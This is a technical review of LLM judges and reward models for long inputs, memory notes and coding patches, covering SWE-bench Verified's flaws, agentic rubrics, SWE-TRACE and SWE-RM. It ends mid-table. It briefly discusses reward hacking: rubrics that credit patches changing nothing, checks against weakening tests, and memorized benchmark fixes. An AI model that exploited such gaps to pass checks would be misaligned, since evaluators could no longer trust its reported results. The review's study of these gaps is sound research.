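Llama 3.3 scored 74.9% at 4K, so the collapse at that length is specific to the two tasks in the first experiment. Gemini and Qwen2.5 did better at 128K than at 4K, probably because the mix of tasks differs. Questions about a single document make up 45% of the benchmark's items at 128K but 4% at 4K. Comparing judges at the same length is therefore safer than comparing scores across lengths.

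*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found no general decline in LLM judges' performance as responses get longer, and on one dataset some judges did better on the longest responses. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that the position of an error in a long response affects accuracy differently across reward models.

The lowest scores in the table can't come from ignoring the document, because a judge that guessed would be right half the time. If v is the share of outputs that contain a usable verdict and a is the accuracy of those verdicts, then

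measured accuracy = v · a.

If at least half of a model's usable verdicts are correct, the share of cases in which it gives a usable verdict is at most twice its measured accuracy. On that assumption, Con-J, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, gave a usable verdict in at most 1.6% of cases at 128K tokens, and Llama 3.3 did so in at most 73%. Gemma 2's context window holds only about 8,000 tokens, so longer inputs don't fit.

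Tang and colleagues found two patterns in the failed outputs. In one, the judge didn't follow the required format or gave a verdict unrelated to the document. In the other, its explanation contradicted its verdict, for instance by describing the first response as better supported and then choosing the second. They take this as a sign that the judges are basically able to evaluate long inputs.

They also found that the judge gave little attention to passages that strongly influenced its prediction, as measured by gradients. They consider this a fault in the judge's attention, but it could equally mean that attention is a poor measure of what a model uses, as Jain and Wallace argued.

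Tang and colleagues extended Con-J's context window from 32K to 128K tokens in two ways, by rescaling how the model represents token positions and by fine-tuning it on long texts. Each method made the model somewhat more accurate on long inputs but considerably less accurate on RewardBench.

### Short judgements in long documents

Training a judge on long inputs requires reliable labels, but even strong models often judge badly at 128K tokens. Tang and colleagues therefore produce the labels from a shortened version of each input. They pick out the passages that matter for the question, and a strong model judges a response from only these passages and the reference answer. They then put the discarded passages back until the input reaches the target length, and train the new judge to give the same judgement from the whole text. For a question about notice periods in a hundred-page lease, the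 strong model would be given only the relevant clause, and the new judge the whole lease.

This first stage uses about 11,500 examples, some of them ordinary short chats. The second stage targets contradictions between verdicts and explanations. Several strong models score each response separately and explain their scores. The judgement closest to the consensus becomes the preferred one, and those furthest from it become the rejected ones. If p is the average log-probability per token that the new judge gives to the preferred judgement, and q is the same average over two rejected ones, then

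loss = log(1 + exp(m − b(p − q))),

where b and m are constants. The margin m means that the preferred judgement has to be clearly more probable than the others before the loss becomes small. About 80,000 short preference pairs in this stage help to preserve the judge's ordinary skills.

Each cell below gives the accuracy before training, then after both stages.

| Judge | 4K | 16K | 64K | 128K | RewardBench |
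|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J 7B | 65.4% / 65.4% | 27.4% / 54.8% | 19.0% / 52.6% | 0.8% / 73.9% | 84.4% / 84.3% |
| Selene Mini 8B | 58.0% / 64.1% | 51.0% / 63.0% | 59.0% / 62.9% | 57.0% / 81.7% | 82.1% / 82.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.5% / 62.7% | 48.6% / 54.8% | 38.8% / 60.3% | 49.6% / 80.9% | 70.6% / 73.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.9% / 60.3% | 34.9% / 55.5% | 44.8% / 64.7% | 25.2% / 87.0% | 81.5% / 78.1% |

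The trained judges matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on long inputs, and only Qwen3 lost noticeably on short ones. But many of their scores are close to 50%, which is chance. At 32K, Con-J improved from 16.8% to 48.2%, as it would if it had stopped producing unusable outputs and started guessing. Training evidently fixed the output format. The 128K results are better evidence that it also improved judgement, because all four judges scored well above chance there.

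Reward models that output a single number cannot fail by breaking the format of a written verdict, as generative judges can. One of them, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, was right on 71.9% of the pairs, weighting tasks by size, without any training in judging long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.5% and the trained Qwen3 scored 60.6%. Further training on the long data left Skywork-Reward-V2 at 72.1%. Much of the weakness of generative judges therefore seems to lie in producing the verdict. However, Skywork-Reward-V2 may also have recognised the worse responses without using the document. Repeating the test without the document would show how much of its accuracy comes from the responses alone.

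### A small test on trained policies

Tang and colleagues also used the judges to choose training data for a policy. The policy wrote two responses to each of 4,000 long prompts, the judge picked one, and the policy was fine-tuned to imitate that response. The table shows average scores on LongBench, a collection of long-context tasks.

| Policy | Before | With the original judge | With the trained judge |
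|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.97 | 34.56 | 35.90 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.81 | 37.54 | 38.01 |

The original judges made both policies slightly worse, while the trained judges improved them by 0.9 and 0.2 points over the starting policies. This is encouraging but weak evidence at level 3, because the gains are small and choosing between two responses puts little optimization pressure on a reward.

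### Judging a model's notes

Many systems avoid long inputs by reading in pieces and keeping notes, which the field calls memory. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the pieces and Φ is the language model, the notes develop as

m₁ = Φ(c₁), then mₜ = Φ(mₜ₋₁, cₜ),

and the model answers from the last set of notes. A fact that it drops along the way is usually gone for good, so developers may want to reward good notes directly.

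*MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 language models could judge such notes. Each model receives the original text of 8K to 128K tokens, two sequences of notes and the results they led to, and chooses the better sequence. The 2,400 pairs cover reasoning about documents, long dialogues and long texts written under many constraints. For the dialogues, Tang and colleagues created the worse notes by skipping some updates.

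Suppose a user says early in a conversation that she lives in Leeds, and much later that she has moved to York. One set of notes records the move and the other doesn't. If the final question is where she lives, only one answer is right, and the judge can use that to choose between them. If the question is about her job, both answers may be right, and the judge has to notice the outdated address in the notes.

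Judges were least stable on the second kind of comparison. Tang and colleagues showed them each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. The judges mostly kept their preference when only one answer was right, but tended to favour whichever answer came first when both were right.

In one such test, Llama 3.3 70B was right 62.1% of the time when the better notes came first and 33.6% when they came second. If all its verdicts were usable, it chose the first sequence about as often when that sequence was worse (66%) as when it was better (62%), so the order affected its choice far more than the notes did. GLM-4.5-Air, the best open model overall, scored 68.3% and 58.6% in the same test.

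### The collapse at 64K and 128K

| Judge | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9% | 79.7% | 78.3% | 73.4% | 68.8% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 67.8% | 63.6% | 76.7% | 66.8% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63.0% | 60.4% | 60.8% | 60.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 58.1% | 58.0% | 44.6% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.9% | 28.8% | 44.2% | 42.8% | 45.6% |

Llama 3.3 performed about as well as the much smaller Qwen3 14B up to 32K, then fell below 50% at 64K and to 35.8% at 128K. Size alone evidently doesn't protect a judge. The window isn't the main cause either, since 64K fills only half of Llama's. Tang and colleagues count unreadable outputs as wrong, so by the same calculation as before, Llama gave no usable verdict in at least 28% of cases at 128K, unless its verdicts were worse than guesses. (Its results by length average 52.9%, while the paper's main table gives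 it 57.6%. The two sets of figures may come from different runs, but the drop is too large for that to explain it.)

Tang and colleagues also examined a case in which Llama judged badly. It gave more weight to rich description than to the instructions and did not detect that a text had put coffee shops on the wrong floors of a building.

One of the memory systems attaches short topic labels to its notes, which makes information easier to find. With these labels, GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy on dialogues rose from 62% to 76%. Giving judges of long texts more of the constraints that the text had to meet helped less. Their accuracy peaked when they had about a quarter of the constraints, then levelled off or fell.

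Later projects therefore reward memory in smaller steps. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) trains a generative reward model to score every step, starting from examples that include the correct evidence. The reward model in *MemGym* (2026) has the narrower task of predicting whether a shorter memory would change what an agent does next.

*TRUSTMEM* (2026) combines a verifier's score for each update with a reward for correct final answers and a reward for brevity:

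brevity reward = 1 − (length of final memory / total length of input).

Notes of 2,000 tokens on a 64,000-token dialogue score 0.97 on this term. Empty notes would score 1, so the term only makes sense together with the others.

### Labels from word overlap

All these accuracies depend on the labels. For summaries, which make up over a fifth of Long-RewardBench, the metric is ROUGE-L. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the response and the reference, then combines that series' share of each text into one score.

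| Response | Shared words in order | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The committee approved the plan | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| Members voted the proposal down | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |

The false response scores four times as high as the true one. Long summaries average out some of these accidents, but a single wrong word in a long text barely changes the score, even though a careful judge should catch it.

Tang and colleagues reduce the risk by choosing pairs in which the better response typically scores 40% to 80% higher, but the example shows that a large difference doesn't guarantee a correct label. Damaging the input gives the label better support, because a summary of half a document will usually be worse than a summary of all of it. This comparison still measures coverage more than accuracy. Word overlap is therefore acceptable for detecting a judge that has collapsed, but too crude for ranking good judges.

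On the ranking items, Skywork-Reward-V2 put two responses in the right order in only 41.0% of 300 cases, significantly below the 50% expected from guessing. Missing rankings can't explain this, because a classifier can always produce one. Either the model has a strong bias towards the responses labelled worse, or many of the labels are wrong.

The overall averages are also hard to interpret. The paper gives 37.5% as the average score for guessing, a figure that assumes credit only for a perfect ranking. But its published formula gives credit for each response in the right place, so guessing would average 43.4%, almost as much as the best trained generative judge (43.9%).

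MemoryRewardBench has a similar problem with its "noise" pairs. The main text describes the worse notes as having redundant material added. But according to the appendix, in some pairs the preferred notes contain the model's mistakes and their corrections, and the rejected notes are the same ones without the mistakes. A judge that sensibly preferred the cleaner notes would be marked wrong on those pairs. No judge scored above 57% on the noise pairs, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 scored over 90% on pairs where the worse notes lacked key information.

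### Reading the evidence and using it

A judge may score poorly on a long input because it couldn't find the evidence or because it found the evidence and didn't use it. Suppose a lease requires 60 days' notice, and a judge prefers a polished response that recommends 30 days to a plain one that recommends 60. To tell which happened, one can ask the judge what notice the lease requires. If it can't answer, it failed to find the clause. If it answers 60 days but still prefers the polished response, the problem is in how it compared the responses.

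The next step is to give the judge only the clause, with the same question and responses. If it now picks the right response, the length of the lease was the problem, perhaps because the judge missed the instructions as well as the clause, and longer training inputs would help. If it still picks the wrong one, it would probably make the same mistake with a one-page lease, much as the reward model that Dou and colleagues studied overlooked the user's needs in a short chat about laptops. In that case, the judge needs data in which the context reverses the preference, such as the RPR pairs.

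The training data for *LONGRM* would suit this test well, because each long example has a short version with the same responses and judgement. Accuracy on Long-RewardBench alone does not separate the causes.

Results from LLM judges of code suggest that context window size is only part of the problem. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that judges did worse when a prompt had to be shortened to fit their context window, but most were still less accurate than the best judge on prompts that fit.

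The collapse is less common in newer models, but the ambiguity remains. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested recent judges on 243 long comparisons and counted missing answers as wrong. GPT-5.6 scored 82.7% with reasoning and 81.3% without. Two judges with 32K context windows scored about 46%, largely because many inputs were too long for them. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.8%, slightly below the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 (73.0%). Opus was far ahead of Haiku on short comparisons that require checking whether an answer is correct (94.7% against 70.1%). The totals don't show whether Opus misread the long inputs, left some unanswered or disagreed with faulty labels.

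## Agentic Rubrics: criteria drawn from the code repository

A code repository is an extreme case of long context because it may contain thousands of files, only a few of which matter for any one patch. A developer can have a coding agent search the repository and write criteria for a good patch, instead of giving a judge the whole repository. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (SWE means software engineering). CARMO also writes criteria for each request, but from the request alone.

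### What the issue leaves out

One of the paper's examples comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Developers can give a database table a default order, which Django drops when a query groups rows, for instance to count the comments on each article. The issue describes a bug in which the query's `ordered` property was still True after grouping. One patch might correct the property, while another might delete the query's ordering, changing the property as a side effect.

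The facts needed to choose between them are in the repository. The code that turns queries into SQL already drops the default order, so it needs no change. Two other methods, `first` and `last`, rely on `ordered`, so a careless fix could change their results. The project's conventions, such as which exception to raise or where a helper function belongs, are also in the code and rarely in the issue.

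### SWE-bench Verified and its defects

Much of the research on coding agents uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is an issue that developers have since resolved. The agent receives the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, and its patch must pass every test in two hidden sets, mostly written for the original fix. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved, and the other checks that the rest of the code still works. OpenAI selected the 500 problems in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three software developers reviewed each candidate for unclear issues and unfair tests.

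The review missed many flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% had serious defects. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test for pylint, a program that checks Python code, imports a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the issue didn't describe. OpenAI chose these problems because a strong model struggled with them, so the percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 defective problems make up 16% of the benchmark's 500.

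Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, searched all 500 problems for tests that are too strict. Two language models read each issue with its tests and flagged the 23% of problems where both thought a reasonable fix could fail. On average, the 30 best agents solved 31% of the flagged problems and 88% of the others. After a language model loosened the tests on flagged problems, 61% of 2,186 rejected patches passed. Some of these patches may be wrong, since loosening a test can also let bad code through. When the model had to loosen the tests on unflagged problems too, 29% of the rejected patches passed.

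Other tests are too weak. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the problems, and the new tests rejected 20% of the patches that had previously passed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one Django problem, 25 patches did not convert a database password to text, and the original tests missed the error because they used only passwords that were already text. The new tests can also be too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the SWE-ABS team found new tests tied to the original fix in 53 problems and had to revise or remove them.

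Even a patch that works may not be good enough for the project. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 patches written by language models. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, after adjusting for their accepting only 68% of the original human fixes. Some patches broke other code or violated the project's standards, and some didn't resolve the issue. METR also showed the maintainers patches that had failed the tests, and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. This seems to contradict Aggarwal and Hu, but the sample is small, and a maintainer's review is harder to pass than a loosened test.

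Language models may also have memorized the answers. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the original fixes, and *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports clear signs of leaked data for more than 65% of the problems in every model tested. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but, according to The Decoder, withdrew that endorsement after finding that about 30% of its tasks were flawed.

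A score on SWE-bench Verified is therefore a poor estimate of how many real issues an agent can resolve. Comparing verifiers (the tests or judges that score candidate patches) is safer if they all choose from the same patches, because a defective problem then affects all of them, though not necessarily equally. A verifier with information about the original fix has an advantage on problems where only that fix passes the tests, so a lead of one or two points is little evidence that a verifier is better.

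### How the agent writes a rubric

Raghavendra and colleagues give the issue and the repository to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which can search files, read them and run commands. It has up to 30 turns, and its instructions forbid it to solve the issue. It can read the existing tests, but not the hidden ones, the original fix or the project's later history. Its only product is a file of criteria on four axes:

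- File change (4 to 8 criteria): the edits are small, in the right place and sufficient.
- Spec alignment (3 to 6): the patch does what the issue asks.
- Integrity (3 to 6): the patch doesn't weaken tests, rename things on a large scale or break public interfaces.
- Runtime (3 to 6): the code should behave as intended when it runs.

Each criterion has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (essential). A second model, GPT-5, receives the issue, the patch and the rubric, and marks every criterion 0 or 1. It doesn't run the patch or open the repository, so anything it needs to know about the code has to be in the criteria. If wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and sᵢ its mark, the patch scores

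S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The example below adapts four criteria from the published rubric for the Django issue and uses illustrative weights. The patch fixes the property but also makes an unnecessary edit to the code that generates SQL.

| Axis | Criterion | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spec alignment | `ordered` is False for a grouped query that has only the default order | 3 | 1 |
| Runtime | `first` and `last` can still rely on `ordered` | 3 | 1 |
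| File change | The code that produces SQL stays as it was | 2 | 0 |
| Integrity | The patch doesn't skip or weaken existing tests | 1 | 1 |

The score is (3 + 3 + 1)/9 = 7/9, or about 0.78.

An essential criterion counts for more of the total score, but a patch can fail it and still earn credit for the others. An empty patch would fail the first criterion and meet the other three, for a score of 6/9, or 0.67. The full rubric for this issue has 22 criteria, and about two thirds of them, read literally, also hold for a patch that changes nothing. In practice the scoring was less lenient than this suggests: patches that failed the hidden tests often scored around 0.4 or 0.5, while those that passed mostly scored between 0.85 and 1. When a verifier only has to choose among 16 real attempts, credit for doing no harm matters little, because most attempts earn it. In reinforcement learning, that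 credit would reliably reward a policy for changing nothing.

### Choosing one of 16 patches

Two open models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, each wrote 16 patches for every problem in SWE-bench Verified. Each verifier then picked one patch per problem, which counted as correct if it passed the hidden tests.

| How the patch is chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
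| Most similar to the other patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests that an agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own fix | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5's direct judgement of the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

These gains come from selecting among patches, since the two models that wrote them did not learn from the rubrics. For Qwen3-32B's patches, the rubrics achieved 63% of the possible improvement over a random choice, compared with 50% for GPT-5's direct judgement, the best alternative. For Qwen3-Coder's patches, the figures were 56% and 41%.

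The lead over direct judgement is 3.5 points for one model and 4.0 for the other, or about 18 and 20 problems. Raghavendra and colleagues give a margin of error of 2.2 points for a score of this kind, which matches one standard error on 500 problems. The lead is fairly uncertain, though less so than if the two scores were independent, because both methods chose from the same patches. The same method also leads for both models.

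The other two methods that explore the repository, generated tests and similarity to the agent's own fix, did worse than direct judgement, which doesn't explore it. Similarity penalises a patch that solves the issue in another way, and generated tests have to run properly and distinguish good patches from bad ones. But running code provides information that a rubric lacks, since combining generated tests with rubrics worked better than using either alone. Rubrics were the cheapest of the three methods. Writing one and marking 16 patches cost an average of $0.29 per problem, compared with $0.52 for tests and $0.74 for a reference fix.

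The rubric scores had an AUC of 0.886 on Qwen3-32B's patches. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch (one that passes the hidden tests) scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The two patches usually come from different problems, and a correct patch for an easy problem may outscore an incorrect patch for a hard one even if the verifier is weak. Selection requires the verifier to rank patches for the same problem, which probably helps explain why selection achieved only 63% of the possible improvement despite the high AUC.

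### What exploring the repository adds

Raghavendra and colleagues measured the value of exploration by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write rubrics from the issue alone, while keeping the marking and the patches the same.

| Basis for the choice | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's direct judgement, no rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric from the issue alone | 36.6% | 52.8% |
| Rubric from the issue and the repository | 40.6% | 54.2% |

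Exploring the repository added 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. With Qwen3-32B, a rubric written from the issue alone was no better than direct judgement, so the whole advantage came from the repository. With Qwen3-Coder, about two thirds of the advantage came from having a rubric at all. The 1.4-point gain is only seven problems and could easily be chance. The paper calls exploration essential for producing specific, unambiguous criteria. The examples support this, but the effect on selection is modest.

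In one example, a project has a bug in how it displays keyboard shortcuts. A rubric written without access to the repository requires a change to the file that "contains HTML generation logic", but a judge who has only the patch can't easily tell which file that is. A rubric written with access names the class `KeyboardTransform` in `transforms.py`.

The experiment may understate the value of exploring the repository. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have memorized parts of these popular repositories in training, perhaps including some of the fixes, in which case it would lose less when it can't open them. OpenAI did not test Sonnet 4.5 for this, but in its tests Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from one of the benchmark's source files word for word. The fixes are also small, averaging about 17 changed lines in METR's sample, and a larger change would touch more interfaces and callers. Repeating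 the experiment on private repositories would remove the memorization problem and give a much better estimate.

The quality of the rubric depends heavily on the model that writes it. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, rubrics by Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as those by Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 54%. Rubrics by Qwen3-32B reached only about 43%, well below direct judgement by GPT-5, partly because Qwen3-32B produced a usable file for only 75% of the problems. By contrast, replacing GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the judge lowered the result by less than 2 points. As in *RubricBench*, writing good criteria was harder than applying them. But a model can learn to write them. After imitating 2,000 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubric-writing sessions, Qwen3-32B was a better verifier than a copy trained to classify patches directly.

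### Criteria stricter than the tests

Some patches pass the hidden tests but score badly on the rubric. The rubric is not necessarily wrong in these cases, because the tests are not always right. Raghavendra and colleagues examined such cases in a sample of 100 problems, counting a score below 0.7 as a rejection. They judged 54% of the failed criteria useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an important edge case. The other 46% were not useful because they demanded one particular solution, repeated another criterion or contradicted the issue.

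In Matplotlib, a plotting library, saving a figure with a small inset chart could crash the program. Qwen3-32B's patch prevented the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero, and it passed the tests. But the library uses that size to arrange the figure, so the inset could end up in the wrong place. The patch failed the rubric, which required the correct position and size. In the Django example, Qwen3-32B's patch also passed the tests, but it cleared a query's ordering whenever a developer added a computed column, whether or not the query grouped any rows.

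Another Matplotlib rubric shows the opposite problem. Users couldn't save certain figures with pickle, Python's tool for storing objects. One criterion allowed the fix to be in either `figure.py` or `Grouper`, a helper class in another file, but a different criterion required a change to `figure.py`. A patch that changes only `Grouper` therefore meets the first criterion and fails the second. This is the same mistake as in the pylint test, but it does less damage here. If a rubric has 20 criteria with an average weight of 2, failing one of weight 3 lowers the score by 7.5% of the total, whereas failing a single test reduces it to zero.

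The split between 54% and 46% is a rough estimate because GPT-5 both marked the criteria and sorted the failures, so it may have been biased against judging its own marks worthless. It also used the original fix and the hidden tests as the reference, so it could have dismissed correct criteria where the tests were wrong.

The human fixes provide a check that doesn't depend on that sorting. Developers had accepted all of them, yet they averaged only 0.82 under Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics. They repeatedly lost points on the criteria for file changes, which sometimes prescribed the location of an edit more narrowly than the developers had. Comparing the rubric scores with the maintainers' decisions that METR collected would be even more informative, because maintainers also reject patches for needless edits and broken conventions, which tests can't detect.

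### SWE-TRACE: a rubric in the training reward

Raghavendra and colleagues did not train a policy to raise its rubric scores, and they name reward hacking as one of the difficulties. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) combined rubrics with tests in training in *SWE-TRACE*.

A language model writes a rubric for each issue. The criteria cover which files and functions the agent should change and how, as well as the agent's conduct, such as whether it repeats useless checks or takes too many steps. A reward model then gives the agent's run a score between 0 and 1. It learned from pairs of runs, using the Bradley-Terry loss. In some pairs, only one run had passed the tests. In others, both runs were plausible, and a language model preferred the one that followed the rubric better.

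The paper's abstract describes feedback on intermediate steps, but in training the reward model scores only the finished run. Unlike the judge in Agentic Rubrics, it reads all the steps. SWE-RM's developers tested whether a verifier should see the steps.

The reward combines this score with the tests:

R = (1 − γ)s if the patch fails the tests

R = γ + (1 − γ)s if it passes,

where γ is between ½ and 1. Suppose γ is 0.7. A run that fails with an excellent rubric score of 0.9 gets 0.27, while a run that passes with a poor score of 0.2 gets 0.76. Passing therefore always earns more than failing, and the rubric ranks the runs within each group. Like the anchor in RLSTA, the rubric still gives the policy something to learn from when every run on a hard issue fails.

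However, γ offers less protection than it appears to. This version of GRPO subtracts the average reward of the runs on an issue and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose two runs both pass, with rubric scores of 0.80 and 0.82. Their rewards of 0.940 and 0.946 are normalized to −1 and +1, as if one had failed and the other had passed. When all the runs on an issue have the same test result, γ cancels out and the rubric alone determines what the policy learns. This happens more often as the policy improves, so flaws in the rubric could matter more late in training.

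Han and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters. They first trained both to imitate short, successful runs. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified problems that the models solved.

| | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 37.8% | 59.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning with tests only | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| Or reinforcement learning with tests and rubric | 38.9% | 63.5% |
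| The same, with guidance during use | 40.7% | 71.2% |

The second and third rows start from the same model, so comparing them isolates the rubric's effect on training. The rubric added 2.7 points for the small model and 2.4 for the large one, and both policies used about 10% fewer tokens per issue. This is evidence at level 3, but the differences amount to only 12 or 13 problems. For the small model, reinforcement learning with tests alone made the policy worse than the imitation-trained model it started from, and adding the rubric brought it to only 1.1 points above that model.

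The comparison also doesn't show which criteria helped. The criteria on repeated checks and step budgets could have produced much of the gain without any knowledge of the repository. Training a third policy with rubrics written from the issue alone, as in the experiment on Agentic Rubrics, would show how much of the gain came from knowledge of the repository.

The last row of the table shows the gain from selection. The policy is the same as in the row above, but it proposes several actions at each step. The reward model scores the run so far with each action added, so here the rubric does judge single steps. In the setting that uses the least compute, the agent carries out only the best action. Selection raised the large model's result by 7.7 points, about three times the gain from training. Choosing among several completed runs reached 69.9% and took 64 minutes per issue instead of 37.

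This larger gain is harder to interpret because, in the published formula, the model that writes the rubric receives a test suite along with the issue and the repository, both in training and in use. Han and colleagues write that the model isn't given the answer. But if the suite included the benchmark's hidden tests, the rubric could reveal what they check. The agent wouldn't have that help on a new issue, because nobody would have written such tests yet.

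## SWE-RM: why good ranking does not ensure good training

In SWE-TRACE, one reward model helped much more when it chose among actions than when it contributed to training. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme case in *SWE-RM*. Two verifiers were almost equally good at choosing patches, but one of them made training collapse. The researchers used what they learned to build SWE-RM, a verifier that scores a coding agent's work without running any code.

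### Scoring a whole run

SWE-RM reads an agent's trajectory, the full record of its messages, commands and tool outputs, followed by the final patch. The prompt then asks whether the assistant resolved the user's request, and the model answers with a single token, YES or NO. The score is

s = P(YES) / [P(YES) + P(NO)].

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.72 and NO a probability of 0.18, the score is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8. The formula leaves out the remaining 0.10, which is spread over other tokens.

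SWE-RM is trained on individually labeled runs, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward model is trained on pairs. SWE-RM's labels therefore determine the scores themselves as well as the differences between them, and about 80% of runs that score 0.8 should succeed.

This makes it possible to measure calibration, the agreement between scores and actual success rates. Shum and colleagues sort the runs into ten groups by score and compute

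calibration error = Σ (share of runs in the group) × |success rate − average score|.

Suppose 40 runs score 0.9 and 24 of them succeed, while 60 runs score 0.2 and 12 succeed. The scores in the first group are 0.3 too high and those in the second are right, so the error is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.12.

### Training data and the 2:1 ratio

Shum and colleagues collected over 400,000 runs in which two Qwen3-Coder models (Flash and the stronger Max) and Claude Sonnet 4 worked on issues from the public collections SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench, SWE-smith and R2E-Gym. About 100,000 of these runs, from some 170 repositories, were usable. They labeled a run positive if its patch passed the tests written for the issue.

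These labels have the same weaknesses as those of SWE-bench Verified. Shum and colleagues removed issues that no run had solved, since many had unfair tests or unclear descriptions. That doesn't help with tests that are too weak. A wrong patch that passes them keeps its positive label, and the verifier learns to give similar patches high scores.

They also varied the ratio of positive to negative runs while keeping the total fixed. The table shows the results on 32 runs by Qwen3-Coder-Max for each problem in SWE-bench Verified. The last column is the share of problems solved when the verifier picks one of the 32.

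| Positive to negative | AUC | Calibration error | Solved with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

Shum and colleagues chose 2:1. The 1:4 ratio has the best result in the last column, but its calibration error is more than twice as large.

Much of the difference in calibration probably comes from the success rate the verifier learned in training. At a 1:8 ratio of positive to negative runs, only 11% of the training runs are positive, but Qwen3-Coder-Max solves 67% of the test problems in a single attempt. If the verifier's scores still averaged 0.11 on Max's runs, they would be about 0.56 too low on average, which is close to the measured error. At 2:1, 67% of the training runs are positive, which almost exactly matches Max's success rate.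 This can't explain everything, because 2:1 also gave better calibration than 1:1 on runs by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, whose 51.6% success rate is closer to the 50% positive share at 1:1. But it suggests that calibration may get worse as a policy's success rate rises during training.

Calibration was also worse with less training data. With 500 training runs, the calibration error was 0.481, about seven times as high as with 100,000. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 runs sometimes chose worse patches when they had more candidates, because each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong patch to get the highest score and be chosen. This decline resembles the one Gao and colleagues found under strong optimisation.

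### Long runs and the context window

Few of these runs fit into a short context window. Shum and colleagues measured what share of runs a verifier could score at each window size and how many problems the selected runs solved.

| Context window | Runs that fit | Solved with selection |
|---|---|---|
| 16K tokens | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32K | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64K | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128K | 99.5% | 73.0% |
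| 256K | 100% | 74.4% |

The results appear to be for Qwen3-Coder-Max. If so, selection at 16K was no better than a single attempt (67.0%), as expected, since the verifier could score almost nothing. Correct patches from long runs have no score, so they can't be selected.

The experiment therefore mainly shows the value of scoring every run. It doesn't show that the verifier makes good use of a run's early steps. Testing that would require deleting those steps from runs that fit, as Dou and colleagues did with conversations. The last increase, from 73.0% to 74.4%, is only seven problems and could be chance. It is also harder to attribute to runs that didn't fit, because only 0.5% of runs were still too long at 128K.

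### Two verifiers with nearly equal selection

In the central experiment, Shum and colleagues compared two early verifiers, A and B. Using verifier A to select among several attempts solved 4.7 percentage points more problems than making a single attempt, and using verifier B solved 4.5 points more, so the two were about equally good by the usual measure.

In reinforcement learning, the policy improved smoothly when verifier A provided the reward, but training with verifier B was unstable and eventually collapsed.

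The two verifiers had differed on other measurements. A's AUC was 0.095 higher, so it was better at ranking successful runs above failed ones, and its calibration error was about a third of B's. Shum and colleagues also plotted the scores of 32 runs on each of eight randomly chosen problems. A mostly gave high scores to successful runs and low scores to failed ones, whereas B's scores for the two overlapped.

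An example with four runs on one issue, two of which succeed, shows why selection hides this. GSPO, the variant of GRPO used here, normalises the rewards within the group, as SWE-TRACE does, and makes the policy more likely to repeat runs whose normalised reward is positive.

| Run | Score from a good verifier | Effect on the policy | Score from an erratic verifier | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
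| Succeeds | 0.9 | +1.15 | 0.9 | +0.88 |
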